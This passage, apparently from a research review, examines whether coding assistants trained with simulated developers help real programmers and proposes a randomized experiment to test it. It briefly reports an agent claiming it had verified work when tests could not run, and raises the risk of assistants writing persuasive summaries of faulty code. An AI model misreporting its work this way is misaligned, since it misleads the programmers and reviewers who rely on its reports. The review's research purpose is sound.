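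The strongest argument for tests is that code has to work before its style matters. In METR's first study, all 11 reviewed solutions that failed the tests also lacked the main function they were supposed to have. Failing fair tests is therefore good evidence that a programmer should reject the code, even if they might not notice the fault, but passing is much weaker evidence that they should accept it.

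Replacing tests with programmers' approval would therefore give up the more reliable signal and make the reward depend on how carefully someone reviewed the code. A maintainer who reads a change line by line can catch problems the tests miss, but a developer's decision to commit a change unread gives no information about its quality. An increase in acceptance is convincing evidence that training helps real programmers only if the code still passes fair tests and the people accepting it reviewed it equally carefully before and after training.

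## What happened when people used simulator-trained assistants

Besides *DiscoverLLM*, which people tried only on writing tasks, three published studies trained an assistant with simulated users and then gave it to people. Only *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) involved code; it asked programmers to fix bugs with a trained coding agent. *CollabLLM* and Suh and colleagues asked people to write documents.

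| Study | What the training rewarded | What participants did | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Finding the functions to change, asking easy questions, following the user's preferences | Fixed bugs in Python projects, with the correct fix on screen | 33 |
| Suh and colleagues | Scores from language models acting as judges | Wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements | 283 |
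| *CollabLLM* | Success at the task, interactivity as judged by a language model, and short conversations | Wrote the same kinds of document | 201 |

### Training a coding agent to ask easier questions

Sun and colleagues used a language model to shorten GitHub issues from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent, an open model called Seed-OSS-36B, received the short version. It could explore the repository and send questions to GPT-5-nano, which had the full issue and played the developer. Most simulated developers also had a preference about questions, such as only one at a time or only multiple-choice.

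During this training, the agent had to list the functions that needed changing, and it wrote no code. The task reward was the F1 score of its list, which is twice the number of correct functions, divided by the number the agent named plus the number it should have named. If three functions need changing and the agent names four, two of them correctly, the reward is 4/(4 + 3), or about 0.57. The reward didn't use unit tests, so the study can't show whether training on unit tests helps programmers.

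Two further rewards concerned the conversation. One depended on how much effort the agent's questions required:

- A question is low-effort if the full issue contains the answer. The agent earns 0.05 if all its questions are of this kind.
- A question is medium-effort if the simulated developer has to say that it doesn't know. Each one costs 0.1.
- A question is high-effort if answering it would take extra work, such as reading code or debugging. Each one costs 0.5.

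The other reward added 0.05 for following the developer's preference and subtracted points for most violations. An agent that finds every function but asks one medium-effort and one high-effort question gets 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, before any adjustment for preferences. These penalties for questions are much larger than Zeng and colleagues' penalty for user effort.

Effort in this scheme depends on what the hidden issue contains, which may differ from the effort a person would need to answer the question. In the library example, "Is there a maximum?" would count as low-effort, and "Do damaged books cost extra?" would count as medium-effort because the reference code doesn't mention damage. A real programmer might know the answer to the second question immediately but have to look up the answer to the first.

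The researchers trained versions of the agent with different combinations of rewards and tested them with simulated developers. In the table, a session counts as low-effort if all the agent's questions were low-effort, but not if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking anything. The last column covers only sessions in which the agent asked a question.

| Training | Functions found (F1, out of 100) | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
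|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and effort rewards | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Task and preference rewards | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success alone made the agent much better at finding functions but worse at following preferences. The extra rewards prevented the decline in following preferences while barely lowering the task score. The evidence that task-only training also made questions more burdensome is weaker. The share of low-effort sessions fell by only about one point, and it rose by two points on a second task, web research.

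The preference score also calls for some caution, because a lower score may partly mean that the agent failed to follow formatting rules few programmers would impose. The score averages 20 preferences, eight of which were not in the agent's training. These included questions written entirely in capital letters, in at least five languages, or with a joke.

A preliminary experiment gives clearer evidence that a reward can encourage too many questions. Without the bonuses and penalties, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions, 51% of which were good. With both, the average fell to 1.10 and the share of good questions rose to 93%. Zeng and colleagues' assistant rarely asked anything, so the same general method can produce an assistant that asks too many questions or one that asks very few.

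The fully trained agent also learned when to ask questions. On the function-finding task, it went from asking about 50% of short requests to asking about all of them, while still asking about few of the full issues. Its task score held up when four other language models played the developer, staying between 54.7 and 58.1. That comparison covers only the trained agent, so it does not show how much of the improvement from training carried over to the other simulators.

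Finally, the researchers had the agent write complete fixes for 100 issues and checked them with unit tests. With short requests and a simulated developer, its success rate rose from 29% before training to about 36%. With the full issues, the rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. The training seems to have made the agent better at getting information from the simulated developer, but not at programming.

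### Programmers who could see the correct fix

Sun and colleagues recruited 33 participants with programming experience through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Most had programmed for more than three years and had used other coding agents. In 300 sessions, they covered each of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified once with each of three agents. Each session began with a short request, and the participant then answered the agent's questions or asked for changes. Participants didn't know which agent they had.

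| Agent | Average overall rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 3.45 | 70% |
| Seed-OSS-36B after training | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

This supports the claim that training with a simulator can make people more satisfied with a coding agent, but not that it helps them get more problems solved, because the two versions of Seed-OSS differed by only one solved session in a hundred.

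Even the gain in satisfaction, 0.30 points, is modest. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, its standard error would be about 0.14, making the gain barely statistically significant. This estimate treats the sessions as independent, but each participant contributed about nine, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

GPT-5 resolved 14 percentage points more problems than the trained agent but received almost the same rating. The trained agent's manner evidently made up for some of its failures. Participants didn't need these bugs fixed, though, and a programmer who did would probably care more about the ones left unresolved.

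The biggest limitation is that the participants could see the full issue and the reference patch, which is the fix the project adopted. This effectively put them in the simulator's role, with access to the specification hidden from the agent. If the agent asked about the issue, they could look up the answer on the same screen. They had no reason to discover new requirements or change their minds.

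Participants could also judge the code against the reference patch. One complaint about GPT-5 was that it added changes, files or tests that weren't in the patch. Someone who had never seen the patch might have welcomed some of these additions, particularly the tests.

Participants needed to see the issue because the bugs came from other people's projects, and they couldn't have answered questions about them otherwise. Showing them the patch is harder to justify, because the person who reports a bug normally doesn't have the fix. The study therefore shows how people respond to the trained agent's questions and manner when they already have the answers, but it is much weaker evidence about programmers who are still working out what they want.

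The resolution rates are hard to reconcile with the earlier unit tests. The study drew on the same 100 issues, on which the untrained agent had passed the tests 29% of the time with a simulated developer and the trained agent about 36%. With people, the rates were 70% for the untrained agent and 71% for the trained one. Participants may have judged the fixes more leniently than the tests did, or used the patch to guide the agent, but these explanations can't be separated using the study's data. The trained agent's advantage also shrank from about seven points with a simulated developer to one point with people. One possible reason is that people volunteer information, which would help an agent that doesn't ask for it.

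### What the participants complained about

Participants praised the trained agent for asking clarifying questions and explaining its reasoning. It asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions and followed their preferences in 67.7%.

Some participants said the agent asked too many questions, repeated itself or asked about things that were too general, although the training was supposed to prevent these problems. It sometimes got stuck in a loop when they couldn't supply a detail. The simulated developer in training also said "I don't know" at times, but the agent apparently didn't learn to move on, despite a penalty of 0.1.

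The agent also asked people more high-effort questions than the other two agents did, although such questions had remained rare in training. This is partly because it asked more questions of every kind. Sun and colleagues also attribute it to a difference between the effort the simulator estimated and the effort people experienced. Such a difference would be expected if effort depends on more than the contents of a hidden issue.

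Other complaints were about the code. The agent sometimes wrote needlessly elaborate fixes, skipped tests that would have caught new errors, or said it had verified its work when the tests couldn't run. The untrained version had similar faults, so the training probably didn't cause them. But none of the three rewards penalized them, since the agent never had to produce working code in training.

### Changing only the simulator

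To isolate the effect of the simulator, Suh and colleagues trained assistants from the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same judges, scoring rules and learning algorithm, and varied only the simulated user. People preferred a trained assistant to the untrained one only when it had been trained with a fine-tuned simulator. They chose that assistant 58.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the one trained with a role-played simulator. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they chose the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3% of the time.

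In each of at least five rounds, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. This is a sensitive way to compare replies, but both assistants had to continue a conversation that the other had partly written. If an assistant asked an early question that would have improved its work three rounds later, the comparison might have missed that benefit. The study therefore measured which reply people preferred at each point and didn't compare finished documents.

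The researchers chose writing partly because most people can do it, unlike Python programming. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the role-played simulator but often found its responses stiff and full of bullet points. It isn't obvious what these reactions to prose would correspond to in code.

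People tested only the simplest role-played simulator. To compare more simulators, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Language models check each reply against a list of about 11 requirements, and the assistant whose reply meets more of them wins. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, with a margin of error of two to three points.

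| Training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-played simulator, 14 billion parameters | 55.4% |
| The same, with opening messages from real users | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 61.3% |
| Personas, newer 14-billion model | 60.0% |
| Personas, newer 32-billion model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion | 68.4% |
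| Fine-tuned simulator, 32 billion | 75.0% |

Real openings and personas helped the role-played simulator, but using a bigger and newer model made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user. Size helped the fine-tuned simulator, although nearly all the gain came from moving up to 32 billion parameters. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced a better result than the largest role-played one. If the pattern holds for code, it suggests that someone building a simulated developer should focus on real programmers' messages before paying for a larger model.

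Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also report that fine-tuned simulators train better assistants than role-played ones. Their simulator privately rates each of the assistant's messages before replying. Using those ratings as the reward worked about as well as separate judges and cut computation by more than half. Both groups trained their simulators on WildChat, so neither result shows what recordings of programmers at work would add.

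### Can other simulators stand in for people?

Tests with people are expensive, and Suh and colleagues suggest that testing an assistant with unfamiliar simulators could be a practical substitute. They built one from later conversations with different ChatGPT models and used it only for testing. With this simulator, the untrained assistant scored 61.1 out of 100. Assistants trained with the three kinds of role-played simulator scored between 73.0 and 76.8, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8.

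This puts the three assistants that people tried in roughly the right order but gets the size of the gains wrong. The assistant trained with the simplest role-played simulator again gained 12 points that people didn't notice. Three assistants are also too few to show how reliable the ordering would be.

With the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between the two kinds of assistant widened as the conversation continued, because the one trained with a role-played simulator (here the version with real openings) handled later messages worse. With the role-played simulator, the gap barely changed. A test that stops after one or two exchanges could miss most of the difference.

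Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulator. It wrote single replies to real conversations from WildChat, and the judges scored each reply separately. On WildBench, it beat all the assistants trained with 14-billion-parameter role-played simulators and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator of that size. WildBench favors this method because it also tests single replies to real conversations. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored slightly higher, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. People did not try the assistant trained without a simulator, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed a difference.

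### Why the choice of simulator made no difference in coding

In WildBench's coding conversations, there was no statistically significant difference between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with the simplest role-played simulator. Neither was significantly better than the untrained assistant on requirements about correct code. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the other trained assistant in creative writing, and 10.2 points more in editing.

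Suh and colleagues' explanation is that coding and mathematics problems tend to have a correct answer, so success depends mainly on the assistant's ability to solve them. In open-ended work, they argue, success depends more on adapting to what the user wants, which their training rewarded.

A model with three billion parameters often fails at programming because the problem is too hard for it, and practice at conversation won't change that. This probably explains much of the WildBench result. During training, the judges also scored helpfulness without running any code.

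But conversation can still matter when a task has a correct answer. Every ColBench task has one, and the assistant can't find it without learning details missing from the request. The models in King and Flanigan's benchmark also solved fewer problems when the simulated developer didn't answer their questions. The explanation therefore applies to programming requests that already contain everything the assistant needs, but not to the incomplete requests that simulated developers are meant to prepare it for.

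WildBench couldn't have detected that kind of benefit because the conversation ends after the assistant writes one reply, so a clarifying question never gets an answer. Suh and colleagues make the same point elsewhere in their paper. Also, the language models that check the requirements read the code instead of running it. The coding result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of simulator doesn't matter for programmers, and no evidence that it does.

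Using hidden tests as the reward could make the choice of simulator less or more important. Unit tests check only the code, whereas judges who read the whole conversation may be influenced by a pleasant but unrealistic exchange. But the assistant's code in ColBench depends on details the simulated developer supplies. If the simulated developer supplies them more readily than real programmers do, the assistant can earn a high reward with habits that later fail with real programmers. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to run a version of this experiment with tests as the reward and programmers as the users.

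### What CollabLLM's participants did

*CollabLLM* trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The training method estimates the value of a reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation and scoring the result. The study with people recruited 201 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, a story or a personal statement, made notes, and worked on the document with one of three assistants for at least eight exchanges. The study included no programming tasks.

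Participants who used *CollabLLM* were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model. They took 15.6% less time than those who used the untrained model with instructions to ask questions. The instructed model often asked unnecessary questions. Participants liked that the trained assistant made them think of things they hadn't considered, though one complained of having to repeat information.

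This result supports the claim about improvement with people, but only for writing. It also conflicts with the study by Suh and colleagues, which followed much the same procedure and found no benefit from a role-played simulator. The two experiments used different base models, rewards and ways of measuring preference. *CollabLLM*'s reward, for example, favored interactivity and penalized long conversations. A role-played simulator can apparently produce an assistant that people like, and the reward may matter as much as the simulator's realism.

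The researchers also trained on coding problems, with a reward based partly on hidden tests. The average pass rate rose from 9.3% for the untrained model to between 11.7% and 14.0%, depending on the training method. The evaluation also used a simulated user in place of a person. The coding result is therefore evidence of improvement only with the training simulator, even though the same paper includes a large study with people.

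*CollabLLM* also tested its coding-trained assistant, without further training, on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. The assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also did so on about 28% of the clear questions, compared with about 10% for the untrained model. The habit of asking carried over to a new task, but a programmer might well notice the unnecessary questions more than the useful ones.

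### Two studies with programmers and other kinds of training

Two other studies had programmers use new coding assistants, but neither assistant had learned by talking with a simulated developer.

In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that keeps notes on the developer's past sessions. The second agent uses these notes to suggest what the developer probably wants, such as small edits or a test for each new function. The researchers built it by prompting existing models. In tests with simulated developers, it raised the share of tasks solved from 18.1% to 59.7% on a benchmark where knowledge of past sessions helps.

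Seventeen professional developers then used the system on their own work for three weeks, the most realistic setting of any study in this section. In 209 sessions, the second agent made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74.1% unchanged and another 12.1% with changes. The study had no comparison group, and Zhou and colleagues say they aren't making broad claims about productivity. The developers were also judging descriptions of their own preferences, not finished code. The study is good evidence that an assistant can learn a developer's preferences from past sessions, but it doesn't show whether training with simulators helps.

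Results from the simulated developers in the same project suggest caution about using satisfaction as a measure. The researchers examined 44 tasks that the agent had failed but for which the simulated developer reported high satisfaction. In most of them, the simulator had given credit for a systematic investigation, and in the rest for clear communication and visible progress, which are real virtues but did not fix the bug.

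Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant that completes code as the programmer types. It learned to continue only while the next piece of code is fairly predictable, and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They trained it on a language model's solutions to programming problems instead of code written by people, and used no conversations and no rewards based on tests.

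Eighteen people worked on a Python problem with this assistant and with an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant made far fewer suggestions, which participants apparently liked, so they accepted only about 17 each, compared with about 21 from the untrained one. The published results don't include whether participants solved more problems with the trained assistant.

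This study also shows how a simulated programmer can differ from real ones. One setting is the minimum estimated probability required for a whole suggestion. Ellis and colleagues set it to 80% in the main tests with a simulated programmer, but used a version with a minimum of about 6% in the study with people because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. If they had relied on the simulated programmer alone, they would have given people a much more hesitant assistant.

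### The study that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a coding assistant in conversation with a simulated developer, rewarded it with hidden unit tests, and then evaluated it with real programmers. The published gains on ColBench come from tests with simulators. In *SWE-WhatIf*, 16 users of coding agents judged simulations of themselves, and 13 agreed that the simulations made requests and reacted as they would, but no assistant had been trained with those simulators. Li and colleagues compared training on simulated and real activity, but scored the resulting models against recordings.

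Paying participants is probably not the main obstacle. Sun and colleagues paid $5 per session, so their 300 sessions cost $1,500. They already had a version of their agent trained only on task success, which is closer to ColBench's training than the version people used. Adding it to the study would have required another 100 sessions, costing $500. That version was still rewarded for finding the right functions, but the comparison could have shown whether people noticed the decline measured with simulated developers.

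## Designing an experiment with real programmers

The hardest part of the missing study is designing it. If the assistants differ in several ways, or the programmers work on the wrong kind of task, a clear result could still have several explanations.

### Which assistants to compare

A comparison between the simulator-trained assistant and the untrained model is the obvious one, but it can't explain a gain. Training with a simulated developer also gives the assistant a lot of practice at writing code that passes tests. That practice might help programmers even if the conversations taught the assistant nothing. The experiment therefore needs four versions of the same base model:

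- the untrained model
- a tests-only version, which trains on the same tasks and hidden tests but receives the full specification and never talks to a user
- a version trained with a role-played simulator
- a version trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real programmers' messages

| Contrast | What a gain would show |
|---|---|
| Tests-only against untrained | Practice at coding helps |
| Role-played against tests-only | Practice at conversation helps, beyond practice at coding |
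| Fine-tuned against role-played | It helps to base the simulator on real messages |
| Role-played against untrained | The whole training helps, for whatever reason |

The tests-only version needs the full specification because, with a vague request and nobody to ask, it would mainly learn to guess. All three trained versions should use the same learning algorithm and number of attempts. Conversations use more computing than single attempts, so the researchers can't also hold computing equal and should report how much each version used.

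Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check that the simulator-trained versions beat the tests-only version with simulated developers, including one that none of the versions trained with. If they don't, there is no improvement to transfer to real programmers. Replaying real users' sessions could also help catch a badly broken version at this stage.

### Tasks without an answer key

Programmers' own tasks suit this experiment best because the programmers know the project, have a reason to care about the result, and may discover new requirements as they work. Assigned tasks, however, make the results less noisy and easier to score because everyone does the same work.

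Unlike in Sun and colleagues' study, participants shouldn't see a reference solution, because it lets them answer questions as readily as the simulated developer does. Without it, a programmer asked about a maximum fee might have to look up the library's rules first, and the experiment needs to capture such differences between real programmers and the simulated developer.

If the researchers have to assign tasks, they can give participants a situation and let them decide what the code should do. For the library, the situation might consist of the existing software, the printed notice about fees and two complaints from members. A reviewer would then judge each participant's code against what that participant decided.

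### METR's trials with developers' own tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) shows how to run a randomized experiment on programmers' own work. Researchers at METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bug reports, feature requests and other jobs, split up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecast, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. Developers recorded their screens, submitted the code for their project's usual review, and reported how long they had worked.

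Developers had to define the tasks first because AI can change what counts as a task. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code, commits or pull requests. Those counts can rise when an assistant writes longer code or a developer splits one job into several, even if no more work gets done.

The trial measured the percentage change in time,

S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1,

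and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the coin flips had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, judging by the forecasts. A regression that took the forecasts into account brought the estimate down to 19%. With only 246 tasks, such accidents matter, which is a good reason to collect forecasts before assigning anything.

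The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that takes an hour without AI would have seemed to take 48 minutes with it, but would actually have taken 71. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged whether AI had saved them time. Researchers who only ask programmers which assistant felt faster could easily choose the slower one.

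*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025, used newer tools, and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

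Both follow-up intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to do half of their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Each of those would have counted as a 90% time saving, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is.

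Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

The newest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30. It randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked everyone to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't compare either model with working unaided, but it shows that switching assistants can now make a large difference to people's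 speed, and the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to current tools.

An experiment on simulator training would also compare assistants with each other, which avoids much of METR's selection problem because nobody has to work without AI. This advantage disappears if one of the assistants is too weak to be useful. InfoPO and SWEET-RL trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a developer who is used to a leading assistant would be unlikely to want such a model for real work. The researchers should use the strongest base model they can afford to train.

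METR's fixed task would be a poor choice for this experiment. The goal is clear from the start, to make a script run faster, so an assistant has little reason to ask what the programmer wants.

### Assigning assistants and hiding which is which

If each programmer uses only one assistant, experience with one can't affect work with another. But programmers differ so much that the experiment would need many more of them. METR has considered assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to each condition, and expects this to reduce statistical power and worsen selection effects among developers.

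It is more efficient for each programmer to use two assistants on different tasks. The tasks have to differ because a programmer repeating one would already know what they wanted. The researchers can pair tasks with similar forecasts and flip a coin within each pair to decide which assistant gets which task.

The weakness of this design is carry-over. After one assistant has asked about a maximum fee, the programmer may start to mention maximums in the opening request, which would also help the other assistant and make the measured difference between them too small. Carry-over can't affect each programmer's first task, so the researchers can check whether the difference between assistants is much larger there.

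Programmers will know whether they have an AI assistant, but they don't need to know which version they have. The versions should have neutral labels, the same interface and similar response times. Programmers will still notice that one version asks more questions, so blinding can't hide the behavior under study. But it can keep them from favoring a version because they know it had special training. Asking them at the end to guess which version they had would show how well the blinding worked.

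In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts described what goes wrong in experiments on how AI affects people's work. The problems include participants' expectations, models that change during the study, and people in the control group who use AI anyway. Saving a fixed copy of each version prevents the models from changing. The third problem would take a slightly different form here, since a frustrated programmer could paste the task into another chatbot. METR's 2025 trial found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings. Tasks pasted into another chatbot should stay in the analysis under the assistant that the coin flip chose, because removing them would remove the sessions in which that assistant did worst. Unfinished tasks should stay in for the same reason, counted as failures.

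One of the experts also pointed out that people often fail to distinguish how well users work with AI now from how well they might after a few years of practice. A programmer may find clarifying questions irritating on the first day but useful in the third week. A warm-up task helps, and the researchers can check whether the difference between assistants changes over successive pairs.

### What to measure

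The most important outcome is whether the programmer ends up with code worth accepting. At the end of each task, programmers should write down what they now want, since it may have changed, and say whether they accept the code. A reviewer who doesn't know which assistant wrote the code then reads it, runs the tests and judges it against that final statement. All reviewers should have the same instructions and the same amount of time, so that bad code is less likely to be rated as good because a reviewer was careless.

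Comparing the two verdicts also gives a measure of how well programmers can check each assistant's work. Wang and colleagues call this verifiability and define it as

V = E[A(s, y)],

where s is the person's judgment, y is the correct one and A is a measure of agreement. If a programmer accepts ten solutions and the reviewer finds three of them faulty, the agreement is 70%. An assistant that writes persuasive summaries of bad work could raise the programmer's acceptance rate while lowering V.

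The experiment should measure the programmer's active minutes, the total time until the task is finished, and the reviewer's minutes. The reviewer's time matters because an assistant that saves the programmer ten minutes but adds fifteen to the review increases the total time people spend working. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

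Corrections are easy to count from the logs, but the researchers should also count answers to clarifying questions. Training might replace five corrections with seven questions, and counting only corrections would make this look like an improvement. A short effort rating after each task can show whether programmers find it more tiring to correct the assistant or to answer its questions.

To test how easy the code is to maintain, the researchers can ask a different programmer to make a small change to it a few weeks later. All of these programmers would use the same standard assistant, whichever version wrote the original code. The researchers would record whether the change works and how long it takes.

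### Testing whether programmers understand their code

A programmer can accept good code quickly and have little idea how it works. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students, who each had 50 minutes to build a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both assistants were based on GPT-4.1.

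The students then answered up to twelve questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from any lines that a question quoted.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

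With each type weighted equally, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. Guessing between two snippets would score 50% on average, so the agent users were slightly better than chance at recognizing code they had submitted minutes earlier. But they predicted the effects of a change just as well as the chatbot users did, so they may have understood how their game behaved without knowing how the code worked.

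Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, colored symbols and a reset button using the chatbot. The agent users had completed the first task faster and more accurately, but they were not significantly better at extending their code. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and poorer understanding lowered them by about 20. The researchers had randomly assigned the assistants but not the students' understanding, so these two estimates are less certain than the quiz results.

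Asking students which tool they preferred wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they preferred the agent although they recognized that it weakened their understanding. Even those who had used the chatbot rated their preference for an agent on new tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot.

The gap would probably be smaller between two assistants that both write the code, but simulator training could still improve or reduce programmers' understanding. An assistant that asks about grace periods and maximum fees makes the programmer think about the rules, as Aporia's questions did. One that learns to present finished drafts makes it easy to accept code without reading it. Among the agent users, students who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the quiz, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. The first group had also scored higher on an earlier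 web programming test, so reviewing the changes may not explain the whole difference.

Only 16% of the students had expected to extend their code. Programmers who have already taken one quiz, however, will probably expect another and read the next piece of code more carefully, so the experiment should hold the quiz once, after the last task.

### How many programmers

Suppose each comparison consists of two tasks, one with each assistant, and has one winner. If training made no difference, each assistant would win 50% of the time. A win rate of 58% is a reasonable target because Suh and colleagues found about that rate on writing tasks with a fine-tuned simulator.

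To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the experiment needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.58 × 0.42)]² / (0.58 − 0.50)² ≈ 304

independent comparisons. The 1.96 corresponds to the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

Comparisons by the same person are not independent, because someone who works well with an assistant once will probably do so again. If each person makes m comparisons and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

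1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The experiment then needs about 669 comparisons, from 134 people.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons | With five per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,722 | 345 |
| 58% | 304 | 669 | 134 |
| 65% | 85 | 187 | 38 |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption that a pilot should check. To detect a win rate of 58%, the experiment would need only 86 people if the correlation were 0.1, but 183 if it were 0.5. Adding more comparisons per person soon helps little. At a correlation of 0.3, the experiment would still need 113 people if each made ten comparisons, and at least about 91 however many each made.

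A study of 134 people is not unusually large. The 16 studies that experts discussed in interviews with Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants. But few of those studies were about software, and experienced programmers are expensive.

### A complete protocol

The main contrast here is between the role-played and tests-only versions, because it isolates what the conversations added.

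1. Train the four versions and confirm that the simulator-trained ones beat the tests-only version with simulated developers. Publish the main contrast, the scoring rule and the planned analysis before recruiting.
2. Recruit 134 programmers who already use coding agents, and give them a warm-up task with each version they will use.
3. Have each programmer list ten tasks of about an hour from their own work, describe each one, and forecast how long it would take with their usual tools. Pair the tasks by type and forecast.
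4. Flip a coin within each pair to assign the two versions, under neutral labels.
5. Let the programmers work in their own repositories without other AI tools, and log their messages and active time. After each task, they write down what they now want, say whether they accept the code, and rate their effort.
6. Send the code to a reviewer who doesn't know which version wrote it.
7. Decide the winner of each pair. If the reviewer accepts only one solution, that version wins. Otherwise, the winner is the version that took less of the programmer's active time relative to the forecast.
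8. Give the quiz after the last task. Four weeks later, have other programmers make a small change to a random sample of the code.

Suppose the reviewer accepts both solutions in a pair. One took 66 minutes against a forecast of 60, a ratio of 1.1, and the other took 81 minutes against a forecast of 90, a ratio of 0.9. The second wins under the scoring rule because its ratio is lower. The rule counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so the researchers should also report acceptance and time separately. It is unknown whether 58% is a realistic target under this rule, because Suh and colleagues' figure came from preferences between replies.

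The main contrast requires 1,340 tasks. If each takes an hour, paying participants would cost $67,000 at the rate in METR's follow-up or $201,000 at the rate in its 2025 trial, excluding reviewers' pay. Comparing the tests-only version with the untrained model would take another 134 people, as would comparing the fine-tuned version with the role-played one. With about 67 people per version, the quiz can detect a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. The gap in Balepur and colleagues' study was more than 0.8 standard deviations.

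With 670 comparisons, the margin of error for the win rate is about 5.6 percentage points. Researchers can therefore decide in advance how to interpret each result, assuming the role-played version won clearly with simulators.

| Win rate of the role-played version over tests-only | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above 55.6% | Evidence for transfer, if reviewers also accept its code at least as often |
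| 52.4% to 55.6% | Undecided; a small gain is possible |
| 44.4% to 52.4% | Evidence against a gain as large as the 58% target |
| Below 44.4% | Practice with the simulator made the assistant worse for programmers |

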